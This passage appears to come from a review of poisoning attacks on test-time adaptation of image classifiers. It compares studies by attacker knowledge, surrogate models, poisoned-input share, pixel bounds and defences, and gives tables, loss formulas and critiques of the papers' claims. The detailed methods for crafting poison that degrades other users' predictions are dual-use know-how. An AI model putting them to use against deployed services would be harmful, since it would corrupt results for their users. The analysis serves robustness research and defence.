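| EATA | 18.03 | 23.76 | 45.20 | 52.32 |
| SAR | 18.94 | 21.86 | 26.80 | 27.38 |

Against TENT, the source model is nearly enough by itself. Against EATA, the attacker adds 27 points of error with the service's answers but less than 6 without them. EATA's entropy filter may be the reason, because an image that the source model misclassifies with high confidence may get a low-confidence prediction from the current model. Returning only labels could therefore help an operator running EATA a lot, at least against these attacks, but would do little for one running TENT.

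With feature matching, the results on CIFAR-100-C are similar. The low-entropy attack produced average errors of 45.15% using the source model, 54.83% using the surrogate and 57.28% using the current model. The high-entropy attack produced 54.94%, 62.01% and 61.61%, respectively. Without feature matching, the high-entropy attack produced the highest error using the source model (54.54%), compared with 48.44% using the surrogate and 48.09% using the current model, so the paper's statement that the surrogate "consistently delivers superior results" is too strong.

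This reversal also shows that the attacks don't make the best use of the current weights, since an attacker can ignore extra knowledge and so can't be weakened by it. A better attack might widen the gap between an attacker with the weights and one with a surrogate, so the small gap in these experiments isn't an upper bound on how much the weights could help.

The comparison also leaves out CoTTA and ROID, the methods that best resisted the same two attacks in the main CIFAR experiments, so it is unknown whether the current weights would help an attacker break them. The attacker also supplied half of all inputs and so received plenty of the model's answers to learn from. Someone sending a few images a day would have a much harder time following the model's changes.

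Withholding the model's outputs does little to stop poison that works through shared batch statistics. The trigger attack of Nguyen and Nguyen usually succeeded in their main experiments, although the attacker had only the source model and saw no outputs. The source model works well as a stand-in for the current one because TENT and similar methods change less than 1% of the weights. The poison has to produce the right activations in the network's layers, and most of those layers' weights still match the public checkpoint.

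### An attacker without the source model

Cong and colleagues gave their attacker neither the source model nor any of its answers. The attacker has to train a surrogate from scratch on data that resembles the target's training data, and relies on poison made with the surrogate also working on the target. All of this happens before the attacker contacts the service, so there are no suspicious queries to notice until the poison arrives.

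The targets were ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The researchers trained the surrogate on 70,000 ImageNet photographs that the targets had not been trained on, shrunk to the size of CIFAR images. To keep the poison from depending too closely on the surrogate, they randomly resized the image at each round of the search. They changed each pixel by at most 32/255, or about 13% of the brightness range.

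The poison depends on the adaptation method:

- For test-time training (TTT), the attacker alters an image so that the surrogate misjudges its rotation in all four orientations.
- For TENT, the attacker makes the surrogate as uncertain as possible. The same images serve against RPL.
- For DUA, which learns from no loss at all, the attacker simply adds random noise and needs no surrogate.

The table gives accuracy (%) for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, before and after poisoning, on clean images and on images with severe glass blur. TENT and RPL process images in batches of 200, so their 8,000 poisoned images make up 40 batches.

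| | Poisoned images | Clean images | Glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 100 | 93.5 → 86.6 | 62.9 → 26.0 |
| DUA | 100 | 93.0 → 65.4 | 58.1 → 46.3 |
| TENT | 8,000 | 91.6 → 84.4 | 63.9 → 57.4 |
| RPL | 8,000 | 91.6 → 87.9 | 63.9 → 60.0 |

A hundred poisoned images ruined TTT's accuracy on blurred photographs, whereas 8,000 lowered TENT's by only 6.5 points. Cong and colleagues suggest that TTT is easier to attack because it updates its whole feature extractor, while the other methods change only the normalisation layers. The TTT model's rotation loss was near zero on benign images and about 1.5 on poisoned ones, which shows that the poison carried over from the surrogate.

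The choice of surrogate may also explain part of the difference. The surrogate for TTT was another ResNet-18 with a slightly different layout, while the one for TENT and RPL was a VGG-11, an older and quite different design. The best surrogate results therefore came from a model that closely resembled its target, and the experiments don't show how well a VGG-11 would have done against TTT.

The evaluation may also understate how vulnerable TENT and RPL are in use. The researchers tested them on batches containing only benign images, so the batch statistics were clean and the figures measure only lasting damage to the weights. A user whose images shared a batch with the attacker's could have had worse results.

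The paper's best-known result is that ten poisoned images lowered a model's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. Its introduction attributes this drop to TTT, but the detailed results show that it occurred with DUA, on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on clean images. The poison was random noise, so the result doesn't show how well surrogates work. It is more worrying in one respect, because anyone can add noise to a photograph.

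DUA's update rule explains why so few images are enough. After each image, it replaces the stored mean with

$$\hat\mu_t=(1-m_t)\,\hat\mu_{t-1}+m_t\,\mu_t,\qquad m_t=0.1\times0.94^{\,t}+0.005$$

where $\mu_t$ is the mean for the new image and altered copies of it. The variance follows the same rule. The first image gets a weight of about 10%. After ten images, the statistics from the entire training set retain only about 45% of the weight, and the ten noisy images have the other 55%. Once the model has seen many images, $m_t$ falls to about 0.005, and ten new images have a combined weight of only 5%. The attacker in the headline result therefore had the advantage of reaching a model that had not yet adapted to anything, and the timing tests by Cong and colleagues confirm that DUA is much harder to damage later.

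This attacker needs no secret information, so an operator has to defend the inputs or the model. Cong and colleagues tried four defences on TTT, with 100 poisoned images and severe fog. Reducing the number of colour levels, JPEG compression, and random resizing with padding all failed. It isn't surprising that random resizing failed, because the attacker had already made the poison robust to it. Adversarial training stopped the attack, but it lowered ordinary accuracy and made each round of training take about 13 times as long. Cong and colleagues list all four defences as ineffective in their introduction, but acknowledge in their conclusion that adversarial training works, with these drawbacks.

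### Why trial and error struggles against a moving target

An attacker without a good surrogate might try to learn from the target directly. Many black-box attacks on fixed models estimate how small changes to an image affect the output. The attacker sends an image $x$, sends it again with a change of size $\delta$ in some direction $u$, and divides the difference between the two outputs by $\delta$. A CIFAR image has 3,072 adjustable values, so this can take thousands of queries.

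If the model changes between the two queries, the estimate picks up a second term:

$$\frac{f_{t+1}(x+\delta u)-f_t(x)}{\delta}=\frac{f_{t+1}(x+\delta u)-f_{t+1}(x)}{\delta}+\frac{f_{t+1}(x)-f_t(x)}{\delta}$$

The first term on the right is what the attacker wants to know. The second comes from the model's own drift and grows as $\delta$ shrinks. Suppose that changing a pixel by 0.01 would raise the probability of some class by 0.0005, a slope of 0.05. If adaptation lowers that probability by 0.001 between the queries, the attacker measures a slope of −0.05 and moves the pixel the wrong way. Other users' images in the same batch also add noise by changing the shared statistics.

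Su and colleagues point out that poisoners also can't see the answers they want to spoil, because those answers go to other people, whereas ordinary query attacks aim to spoil the attacker's own image. Poisoners could send clean images afterwards to check how well the model still works, but each check uses up budget and updates the model again. They also can't undo a failed attempt and try a different poison on the same model, because the first attempt has already changed it.

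These obstacles depend on how the service adapts. A model that resets its weights after each batch doesn't drift, and an attacker who could fill a whole batch alone would avoid the noise from other users. Query attacks might then work quite well, though only for harm that happens within a single batch. If the model does drift, the attacker can avoid the problem by doing the trial and error on a surrogate on their own computer, where nothing changes between attempts.

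### Poisoning with unaltered images

Hoang and colleagues' attack, Reusing of Incorrect Predictions (RIP), needs only the labels the service returns and a set of images whose correct labels the attacker knows, so it doesn't have to estimate slopes. The attacker picks one class, such as dogs, and submits pictures of it in conditions the model handles badly. Whenever the model mislabels a picture, the attacker keeps it and sends it again in later batches.

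An adapting model updates on its own predictions. Each time it is given an image of a dog that it has labelled as a cat, it becomes more confident that such images show cats. It then mislabels more dogs, which gives the attacker more images to reuse. The attacker never alters a pixel, so a detector that checks for tampering won't flag these images.

Hoang and colleagues argue that data augmentation makes the attack stronger. Many adaptation methods train on altered copies of each image as well as the original. If the original is mislabeled, so are the copies, and the error spreads to nearby images. They tested this on a simple model that separates two bell curves. The model collapsed, giving nearly every input the same label, only when the attacker reused wrong predictions and the model also trained on noisy copies. Without the copies, the boundary between the classes moved but the model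 did not collapse completely.

The main experiments ran for 500 rounds on batches of 64 images corrupted by impulse noise. The figures below are error rates (%) before and under the attack, averaged over all classes. RMT, RoTTA, TRIBE and PeTTA are newer methods than CoTTA, and PeTTA is the researchers' own.

| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 72.9 | 39.4 | 81.6 |
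| EATA | 29.5 → 34.9 | 29.3 → 42.5 | 75.7 → 75.7 |
| CoTTA | 31.1 → 34.2 | 42.6 → 43.8 | 75.2 → 75.9 |
| RMT | 28.7 → 35.0 | 33.7 → 41.6 | 71.8 → 75.0 |
| RoTTA | 44.9 → 58.7 | 37.5 → 53.5 | 81.1 → 82.4 |
| ROID | 28.4 → 37.2 | 28.9 → 47.3 | 70.6 → 75.4 |
| TRIBE | 45.4 → 55.0 | 36.1 → 56.9 | 77.4 → 79.8 |
| PeTTA | 33.9 → 47.0 | 36.3 → 46.2 | 74.4 → 81.7 |

On CIFAR-100-C, every method under attack did worse than the model without adaptation. The damage also spread far beyond the chosen class. If a model got every image in one of the 100 classes wrong and nothing else changed, its average error would rise by at most one percentage point, but ROID's rose by 18. RIP is therefore poorly suited to quietly harming one kind of user, but effective for general disruption.

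ROID's result is also a reason for caution about claims of robustness, because it shows that a method can resist carefully altered images and still fail against ordinary ones. On the same benchmark, Su and colleagues tried several evenly spread attacks, and none raised ROID's error by more than about three points. Those attackers had the source weights and altered their images by up to 30% of the brightness range, whereas the RIP attacker lacked the weights and used unaltered images. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including how much of the stream the attacker controls.

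The two papers also seem to disagree about augmentation. Su and colleagues found it to be one of the best defences, while Hoang and colleagues treat it as the main cause of the weakness. Both could be right, because altering an image can disrupt fragile poison but doesn't correct a wrong label on a natural photograph. CoTTA uses augmentation and resisted both kinds of attack fairly well on the CIFAR benchmarks. Hoang and colleagues reduced the damage by taking the training labels from a slowly averaged copy of the model, as CoTTA does, and also by making the average change more slowly.

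But augmentation can't be the whole explanation. Hoang and colleagues write that RIP can succeed only against methods that use augmentation, yet EATA's error on CIFAR-100-C rose by 13 points, and they note that EATA doesn't use it. Another possible cause is that the attacker sends hundreds of batches containing a single class. That alone might disrupt a model that relies on a mixture of classes, even if it labelled every image correctly. The researchers report no test with correctly labelled images from one class, which would separate the two effects.

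RIP needs very little knowledge, but it isn't stealthy. In the experiments, the attacker sent 32,000 images with no other users' images in the stream, which Hoang and colleagues acknowledge is a limitation. Benign images in between might repair some of the damage. Many of the attacker's submissions are repeats, so an operator could look for repeated images, although an attacker with a large enough collection could rotate through it. Some repeats will come from honest users, who may well resubmit a photograph after getting a wrong answer, and each attempt trains the model a little further in the wrong direction.

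## Does the attacker need to see other people's inputs?

The attacker usually doesn't need to see other people's inputs. Seeing them lets the attacker fit the poison to particular victims, but the attacker can largely substitute similar images. It matters more whether the poison is in the same batch as the victims' images, because an attacker in a separate batch can do harm only through lasting changes to the weights. Papers often use "access to benign data" to cover seeing victims' inputs, having similar images, and sharing a batch with victims, which hides large differences between their attackers.

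### Four kinds of access

An attacker who can read the victims' inputs has their actual images before the model processes them, as the insider in the DIA experiments does. Similar data is other images of the same kind, such as other photographs of road signs, ideally taken in the same weather.

The attacker can easily know the true labels of their own images, since they can photograph objects they recognise. They would have to see the victims' images before they could label them. Whether the attacker shares a batch with victims depends on how the operator groups inputs, not on what the attacker knows, so they can share a batch with people whose images they never see.

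| | Reads victims' inputs | Uses own similar images | Uses true labels | Shares victims' batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | Not needed | Victims' labels, for general damage | Yes |
| Rifat and colleagues | Yes | Not needed | No | Yes |
| Su and colleagues | No | Yes | For own images | Unclear |
| Nguyen and Nguyen | No | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Cong and colleagues | No | Yes | Only to train a surrogate | No |
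| Hoang and colleagues | No | Yes | For own images | No |

Su and colleagues suggest that the attacker could start from any public images. But in their published algorithm, the attacker's images come from the same batch of test data as the other users' images, so both have the same corruption. A real attacker might not know that the victims' cameras are in fog, and poison made from clear photographs might work less well.

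### Fitting the poison to the images that count

Scoring DIA on the images the attacker used to fit the poison is like testing a classifier on its training data. The result may not hold for other images, even ones in the same batch.

In the earlier formula for a single normalised channel, a poisoned activation's influence on the victim's output is proportional to $1+z_v z_i$, where $z_v$ and $z_i$ are the victim's and the poisoned activation's distances from the batch mean, in standard deviations. With $z_i=10$, the factor is 11 if the victim's activation is at $+1$ but $-9$ if it is at $-1$, so the same change to the poison moves the output in opposite directions in the two cases. An attacker who can see the victim's image knows which case applies and can choose the change to suit it. One who can't, and considers both cases equally likely, gets an average factor of 1, the same as for a poisoned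 activation at the batch mean.

This exaggerates the handicap, because activations aren't random. Photographs of cats tend to activate the same channels, so an attacker who knows only that the victim will send a cat can predict many of the signs. An attacker who wants general damage doesn't need the signs, since inflating the variance weakens everyone's features. This may be why DIA stayed largely effective when Wu and colleagues tried it without access to the benign inputs.

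Su and colleagues also object that poison fitted to one batch's statistics may leave no lasting damage. This is a separate problem from poison being too closely fitted to particular images, and an operator who mixes customers' images needs to know about both. Researchers could test for the close fit by hiding some of the batch's benign inputs from the attacker and counting the errors on those. To find out whether the damage lasts, they would have to count errors in later batches.

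### Replacing the victims' images with stand-ins

Su and colleagues start from DIA's two-level optimisation and remove what their attacker can't have. They leave out the operator's weight update, as the simplified version of DIA does, and use the surrogate in place of the current model. They then replace the victims' images with the attacker's own clean images:

$$\min_{B_a}\;\frac{1}{|B_{ab}|}\sum_{x\in B_{ab}}L_{\text{attack}}\big(x;\,\hat\theta_t(B_a\cup B_{ab})\big)$$

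Here $B_a$ is the set of poisoned images, and $B_{ab}$ is the set of clean images that stand in for the victims' images. The surrogate $\hat\theta_t(\cdot)$ takes its normalisation statistics from the images in the brackets.

The stand-ins share a batch with the poison during the search, but they are not submitted with it in the attack. The easiest way to spoil the model's predictions on them during the search is to distort that batch's mean and variance. When Su and colleagues plotted the features of the resulting images, the poisoned ones lay far from the benign ones. They argue that such poison has little effect on inputs in a different batch. The attacker could submit the stand-ins too, but would then use half the budget on harmless images.

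That argument assumes the service keeps different customers' images apart. If it mixes them, the attacker can submit only the poison, because the victims' images will take the place of the stand-ins in the real batch. The trigger attack of Nguyen and Nguyen works this way, and it redirected the model's predictions on most of the victims' images.

Su and colleagues instead get rid of the stand-ins as targets. The attacker now tries to make the model wrong about the poisoned images themselves, while keeping their internal features like those of clean images:

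$$\min_{B_a}\;\frac{1}{|B_a|}\sum_{\tilde x\in B_a}L_{\text{attack}}\big(\tilde x;\,\hat\theta_t(B_a)\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad D(P_a,P_{ab})=0$$

$P_a$ and $P_{ab}$ are the distributions of features for the poisoned and clean images, and $D$ measures the difference between them.

To calculate $D$, the attacker looks at the activations just before each normalisation layer. An image has many activations per channel there, one for each position in the picture. The attacker takes their mean $\mu$ and their covariance $\Sigma$, which records how the channels vary together, and compares each poisoned image with its clean original:

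$$L_{\text{reg}}=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathrm{KL}\big(G_l\,\|\,\tilde G_l\big)$$

$L$ is the number of layers, $G_l$ is a bell curve with the clean image's $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ at layer $l$, and the tilde marks the poisoned image's version. With one channel, the divergence is

$$\ln\frac{\tilde s}{s}+\frac{s^2+(m-\tilde m)^2}{2\tilde s^2}-\frac12$$

for a clean image with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. If the clean image has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, moving the poisoned image's mean to 1 costs 0.5, while moving it to 10 costs 50. The constraint therefore makes extreme activations very expensive. It doesn't cover the final features, which have to change if the model is to mislabel the image.

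In practice the constraint is a penalty whose weight starts at zero and grows during the 40 rounds of search as long as a mismatch remains. This moves the poisoned images closer to clean ones without making them match exactly.

### Why the harm carries over to other people's images

Su and colleagues justify the constraint with an argument about generalisation. If the poisoned images have the same feature distribution as clean ones, the average attack loss should be the same on both:

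$$P_a\to P_{ab}\;\Rightarrow\;\mathbb E_{P_a}[L_{\text{attack}}]\to\mathbb E_{P_{ab}}[L_{\text{attack}}]$$

An attack that works on the attacker's own images should then work on the victims' images. They cite probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a theory of when results on a random sample carry over to new draws from the same source.

The argument fails if taken literally. If the poisoned images matched clean ones in every feature that affects the model's answer, the model would treat both kinds alike. The surrogate's weights stay fixed during the search and it gets most clean images right, so it would get most poisoned images right too, and the attack would fail. The attack works only because the final features differ, so you can infer little about the loss on clean images from the loss on poisoned ones. PAC learning also applies to random draws, whereas the attacker has searched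 for images with an unusual loss.

The paper's appendix has a better explanation, based on what the model learns from its own answers. If a poisoned cat image has ordinary early features and the model confidently labels it a dog, the update strengthens the link between those features and "dog". Other people's cat images have similar early features, so the mistake spreads to them. Poison with bizarre features would instead change how the model labels images nobody else sends.

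On this account, the constraint helps the attacker damage the weights, but it also prevents most of the harm that DIA does through shared statistics. A channel's batch mean and variance depend only on each image's own mean and variance in that channel. If every poisoned image matched its clean original in both, the batch statistics would be exactly the same as with the clean originals.

Su and colleagues measured the constraint's effect by running both of their attacks with and without it, crafting the poison on the surrogate each time. The table gives percentage error rates on benign inputs.

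| | No attack | Low-entropy: without → with | High-entropy: without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, TENT | 19.72 | 20.22 → 54.07 | 72.77 → 73.86 |
| CIFAR-10-C, EATA | 18.03 | 20.16 → 45.20 | 21.93 → 29.73 |
| CIFAR-10-C, SAR | 18.94 | 19.71 → 26.80 | 19.51 → 24.56 |
| CIFAR-10-C, average | 18.90 | 20.03 → 42.02 | 38.07 → 42.72 |
| CIFAR-100-C, TENT | 60.25 | 38.71 → 73.93 | 81.49 → 92.08 |
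| CIFAR-100-C, EATA | 32.20 | 31.87 → 47.30 | 32.16 → 37.86 |
| CIFAR-100-C, SAR | 31.62 | 31.95 → 43.25 | 31.68 → 56.09 |
| CIFAR-100-C, average | 41.36 | 34.18 → 54.83 | 48.44 → 62.01 |

The low-entropy attack is almost harmless without the constraint. On CIFAR-10-C it raised the average error by about one point, compared with 23 points with the constraint. On CIFAR-100-C the unconstrained version even helped TENT, which drifts badly there without any attack. Against TENT on CIFAR-10-C, the high-entropy attack works almost as well without the constraint, probably because uncertain images produce large updates however odd they look. The constraint matters much more against SAR on CIFAR-100-C, where the unconstrained attack had no effect and the constrained one raised the error by 24 points.

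Ordinary-looking features alone don't make an attack strong. When Su and colleagues added the surrogate and the constraint to MaxCE, the standard evasion attack, TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C rose only from 18.55% to 23.61%. MaxCE and the low-entropy attack both make the model misclassify the attacker's own images. The main difference is that the low-entropy attack spreads the wrong labels evenly over the classes, so spreading them seems to matter as much as the constraint does.

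These experiments show that an attacker can do serious damage without seeing anyone else's images. Su and colleagues never gave one of their own attacks access to those images, so we can't tell how much more damage that access would allow.

### Do poisoned and benign inputs share a batch?

In their main text, Su and colleagues describe batches that mix poisoned and benign images. They require a realistic attack to poison only part of a batch, and their pseudocode has the model classify both kinds of image together. But their appendix describes separate batches, with a "poisoned minibatch" appearing at regular intervals in the stream. The attack itself fits the appendix better, since the surrogate computes its normalisation statistics from the poisoned images alone, as if the attacker filled the whole batch.

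The results also fit better with the attacker's inputs being in separate batches from benign ones. In these experiments the attacker supplies half of all inputs and may change pixels by up to 30% of the brightness range. Suppose a channel has mean 0 and variance 1, and half of a mixed batch moves up by just one standard deviation. The mean would rise to 0.5 and the variance to 1.25, so a benign activation of 1 would be normalized to 0.45. Similar shifts in many channels should cause many errors in any method that relies on batch statistics. Yet SAR's error on CIFAR-10-C was 19.51% under the unconstrained high-entropy attack, compared with 18.94% without an attack, and TENT's error was slightly lower under MaxCE than without an attack.

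When Rifat and colleagues ran DIA with the poison in a shared batch, TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 19.72% to 33.62%. Their attacker controlled only a fifth of the batch and could change each pixel by at most 8/255, but could see the victims' inputs and labels.

This evidence isn't conclusive, because poisoned inputs can share a batch with other inputs and still do little. In the same tests by Rifat and colleagues, an attack based on TePA's objective raised TENT's error by only about one point. To distort the statistics enough to matter, an attacker seems to need either to do so deliberately or to make alterations much larger than 8/255.

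If the attacker's images and other users' images were in separate batches, the good results for CoTTA and ROID show that these methods resist lasting changes to their weights, but not that they protect users whose images share a batch with the attacker's. If the batches were mixed, the results are considerably stronger evidence of robustness. Running the same attacks with separate and mixed batches, and counting errors in the poisoned batch and in later ones, would show whether the methods protect users in both cases.

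### An attack that needs no labels

Rifat and colleagues restrict the attacker differently. In their Feature Collapse Attack (FCA), the attacker sees every image in the batch but knows none of the correct labels. The attacker also knows the adaptation method and gets the current weights from a malicious insider. In the main tests, the attacker alters 40 images in a batch of 200, searches for 100 rounds, and tries to raise the error rate on the other 160.

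One argument is that even an insider would see only the model's predictions, because a service that adapts at test time has no labels to steal. This is a good argument for attacks on a long stream of images, but it is weaker for a single batch, which an insider with enough time could label by eye.

Labels seem to matter a great deal to DIA when the aim is general damage. When Rifat and colleagues gave DIA the model's own predictions instead of the true labels, TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C rose to only 20.67%. They attribute this to mistakes in the predicted labels, but those can't easily explain the whole difference, because about 80% of the predictions were right. Suppose the poison flipped 14% of the right predictions and 14% of the wrong ones. Flipping the right ones would add 11.2 points to the error, and flipping the wrong ones would remove at most 2.8, for a net rise of at least 8.4.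 Wrong predictions are probably easier to flip, which would reduce the rise, but the measured rise was less than one point. A better-tuned DIA might therefore do more with predicted labels than this test suggests.

To design an attack without labels, Rifat and colleagues start from a formula for robust risk, the chance that a model is wrong about an image or that a small change to the image would make it wrong. With $F(x)$ as the model's prediction and $y$ as the true label, their theorem amounts to

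$$R=P\big(F(x)\neq y\big)+P\big(\text{a small change alters }F(x)\big)\cdot P\big(F(x)=y\big)$$

The formula suggests that an attacker should make more predictions wrong and also make predictions unstable, above all where the model is probably right.

The theorem isn't true in general. Its proof replaces the average of a product with a product of averages, which is valid only if a prediction's stability is unrelated to its chance of being right. But unstable predictions are usually the doubtful ones. Suppose half of all images are clear, and the model is always right about them, even after a small change to the image. The other half are unclear, and the model is right about them half the time, but a small change always alters its answer. The model is wrong about 25% of all images, and small changes would make it wrong about another 25%, so the robust risk is 50%. The theorem's formula gives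 25% plus 50% × 75%, or 62.5%. The mistake doesn't invalidate the attack, which weights each image separately and is best judged by its results.

FCA also draws on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of many networks. The last-layer features of each class gather tightly around the class average, the class averages end up equally far from the overall average, and the network in effect assigns each image to the nearest class average. The attacker maximises

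$$L=\sum_{x}\Big[d\big(h(x),\mu_{\hat c}\big)-d\big(h(x),\mu_G\big)+\hat p(x)\,d\big(h(x),h'(x)\big)\Big]$$

where the sum runs over the benign images. Here $h(x)$ is an image's last-layer features, $h'(x)$ is the same after the update, $\mu_{\hat c}$ is the average for images with the same predicted class, and $\mu_G$ is the average for the batch. The distance $d$ depends on the angle between two sets of features, and $\hat p(x)$ is the model's confidence in its prediction.

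The first term pushes images away from their predicted class. The second pulls them all towards the batch average, so the classes overlap. The third rewards any change in the features, with more weight on confident predictions. Computing each term requires the victims' images but no labels.

The third term causes most of the damage. Against TENT on CIFAR-10-C, it raised the error to 33.11% by itself, compared with 37.95% for all three terms together. The first term alone reached only 20.93%. An attacker who can read the batch can therefore achieve most of the effect without much theory, by making the model's features change as much as possible.

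The table gives TENT's error rates, in per cent. The CIFAR tests cover all five severities and the ImageNet-C test covers severity 3.

| | No attack | DIA, predicted labels | DIA, true labels | FCA, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 19.72 | 20.67 | 33.62 | 37.95 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 49.39 | 52.67 | 62.64 | 62.21 |
| ImageNet-C | 42.33 | 45.11 | 50.65 | 50.63 |

FCA did about as well without labels as DIA did with them, and better on CIFAR-10-C. The four other adaptation methods in the study showed a similar pattern. An attacker with labels could ignore them and run FCA, so the CIFAR-10-C result means that DIA makes poor use of its labels. One possible reason is that DIA's loss keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer, so the search may needlessly keep targeting images the model already misclassifies.

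Taking away the current weights made little difference, as FCA still raised TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C to 35.98% with only the source model. Rifat and colleagues didn't test an attacker who lacks the victims' images, but Nguyen and Nguyen came close when they refitted FCA to the trigger task. Their version used only the attacker's own images and still redirected most of the victims on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. The goals are too different for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that images similar to the victims' and a shared batch are enough.

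### How well defences stop it

The defence results are less bleak than the paper's summary, which calls existing defences almost ineffective. Blending stored statistics with the batch's seemed to help only a little. With a weight of 0.8 on the stored statistics, TENT's error under attack on CIFAR-10-C fell from 37.95% to 33.56%. But Rifat and colleagues don't report the error without an attack for each weighting. Relying on stored statistics loses some of the benefit of adaptation, so part of the 33.56% may come from that loss rather than the poison, and blending may have blocked more of the attack than the fall in error suggests.

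Adversarial training protected well against FCA. On CIFAR-10-C, FCA raised the error of an adversarially trained network using TENT from 16.22% to only 18.01%. Adversarial training did not reduce accuracy there, since a standard network of the same type had an error of 16.98% without an attack. On CIFAR-100-C, FCA raised the error from 41.59% to 42.57%, but the standard network's error without an attack was only 30.91%. An operator guarding against occasional attacks would therefore lose more than ten points of accuracy even when there was no attack. The protection was also weaker when the attacker followed a limit on the total change to an image instead of the per-pixel limit used in training. The error then rose to 20.14% on CIFAR-10-C and 45.22% on CIFAR-100-C.

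AugMix, which trains a model on mixtures of ordinary image distortions, gave a lower error without an attack but less protection. FCA raised TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C from 14.81% to 23.21%, a smaller rise than in the main tests, though those used a different network. Rifat and colleagues still consider such models highly vulnerable, which is reasonable because the attack increased the number of mistakes by more than half.

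## How many inputs, how much alteration, and when

A few malicious images can change the model's answer for a victim if they all reach the victim's batch. On a busy service, an attacker whose images are a small, spread-out share of the traffic will rarely get that many into one batch. Lasting damage to the weights usually takes a larger share of the traffic, and later benign inputs can repair much of the damage. The published results are hard to compare because researchers give their attackers very different budgets.

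### What each study allowed

An attack budget covers the share of inputs the attacker controls, the perturbation bound, the number of queries and the timing of the attack. The table shows what each study allowed, listing the settings of the main experiments first.

| | Share of inputs | Perturbation bound | Queries apart from the poison | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 2.5–20% of a batch; up to 64% in one test | None; 8/255 and others in extra tests | None | In the victim's batch |
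| Cong and colleagues | 100%, for 100 or 8,000 images; 0–100% in a timing test | 32/255 | None | Before other users; other orders in timing tests |
| Su and colleagues | 50%; also 10% and 20% | 0.3, or 76.5/255 | None | Spread out or concentrated |
| Rifat and colleagues | 20% of a batch | 8/255 | None | In the victims' batch |
| Hoang and colleagues | 100% | No alteration | Images sent to find mistakes | Throughout 500 rounds |
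| Nguyen and Nguyen | 50% of a batch; also 10–50% | 16/255 | None | In the victims' batch |

A study can strictly limit what the attacker knows while setting loose limits on what they can send. For example, Su and colleagues poison 50% of the inputs in their main experiments, which would be 75,000 images on the usual CIFAR-10-C stream of 150,000. Nguyen and Nguyen adopt the same one-to-one ratio as their default, citing that paper.

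Su and colleagues gave the attacker a generous budget. This strengthens their finding that CoTTA and ROID are robust on the CIFAR benchmarks, because an attacker with fewer inputs and smaller alterations should do no better. But it also makes the damage they found to TENT a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do.

### An unexplained difference in the pixel limit

Su and colleagues state a bound of 0.3 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, almost ten times the common bound of 8/255. Nguyen and Nguyen use 16/255, or about 0.06, and cite Su and colleagues for it, but the only bound stated in that paper is 0.3.

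As printed, the algorithm in Su and colleagues' appendix does not enforce the bound. It moves each pixel by 0.01 in each of 40 rounds and only keeps the result between black and white, so it could change a pixel by 0.4. Nguyen and Nguyen used Su and colleagues' published code for their comparison and may have taken 16/255 from it. If so, Su and colleagues' experiments used a stricter bound than their paper states.

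A change of 0.3 can be easy to see in a clean photograph, but Su and colleagues argue that severe corruption makes the changes less noticeable and that a person might miss them. They report no results at any other bound, so it is unclear how much of the damage to TENT depends on such large changes.

### How damage grows with the attacker's share

Su and colleagues repeated some of their CIFAR-10-C tests with smaller shares. The table gives error rates on benign inputs, in per cent.

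| | No attack | 10% poison | 20% poison | 50% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT, high-entropy attack | about 20 | 39.20 | 62.19 | 73.86 |
| TENT, low-entropy attack | about 20 | 22.44 | 27.60 | 54.07 |
| EATA, high-entropy attack | about 18 | 19.59 | 20.10 | 29.73 |
| EATA, low-entropy attack | about 18 | 22.20 | 28.29 | 45.20 |
| SAR, high-entropy attack | about 19 | 19.33 | 20.74 | 24.56 |
| SAR, low-entropy attack | about 19 | 19.90 | 21.30 | 26.80 |

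The high-entropy attack on TENT works whatever the budget, but at a 10% share neither attack raised SAR's error by as much as one point. An operator running SAR and most users would probably not notice a change that small. The paper's conclusion that both attacks work whatever the budget is therefore too broad.

TENT is much more vulnerable. The unadapted model has an error of about 44% on this benchmark. TENT still did slightly better than that with 10% poison, but much worse with 20%.

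The high-entropy attack on TENT also causes the most mistakes per poisoned input at the lower shares. When the attacker sends 10% of the inputs, there are nine benign inputs for each poisoned one, so an 18.5-point increase in the error rate means about 1.7 extra mistakes per poisoned input. The figure is also about 1.7 at a 20% share, but only 0.5 at 50%. The attacker has little left to gain at that point, because the model is already wrong about three quarters of the time and random guessing among ten classes would be wrong only 90% of the time.

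The low-entropy attack on TENT behaves differently. When the share of poisoned inputs rose fivefold, from 10% to 50%, the extra error rose about twentyfold, from 1.7 to 34.4 points. Benign inputs may outweigh a few confident wrong answers during the updates but not a large number, though the experiments don't test this.

For an attack through shared batch statistics, the relevant share is the one in the victim's own batch. Wu and colleagues measured how often DIA redirected a single victim as they varied the number of poisoned inputs in a batch of 200. The success rates, in per cent, were:

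| Poisoned inputs | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, batch statistics only | 80.80 | 99.47 | 100.00 | – |
| ImageNet-C, TENT | 75.73 | 98.67 | 100.00 | – |
| CIFAR-100-C, batch statistics only | – | 46.80 | 93.73 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR-100-C, TENT | – | 26.40 | 72.80 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR-10-C, batch statistics only | – | 25.87 | 55.47 | 92.80 |
| CIFAR-10-C, TENT | – | 23.20 | 45.73 | 83.87 |

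In tests with 1 to 128 poisoned inputs against the method that only refreshes batch statistics, attack success came close to 100% at 16 inputs on ImageNet-C, 32 on CIFAR-100-C and 64 on CIFAR-10-C. Five poisoned inputs redirected about four victims in five on ImageNet-C, while ten redirected only about one in four on CIFAR-10-C. An operator therefore can't rely on one safe share of poisoned inputs for every system.

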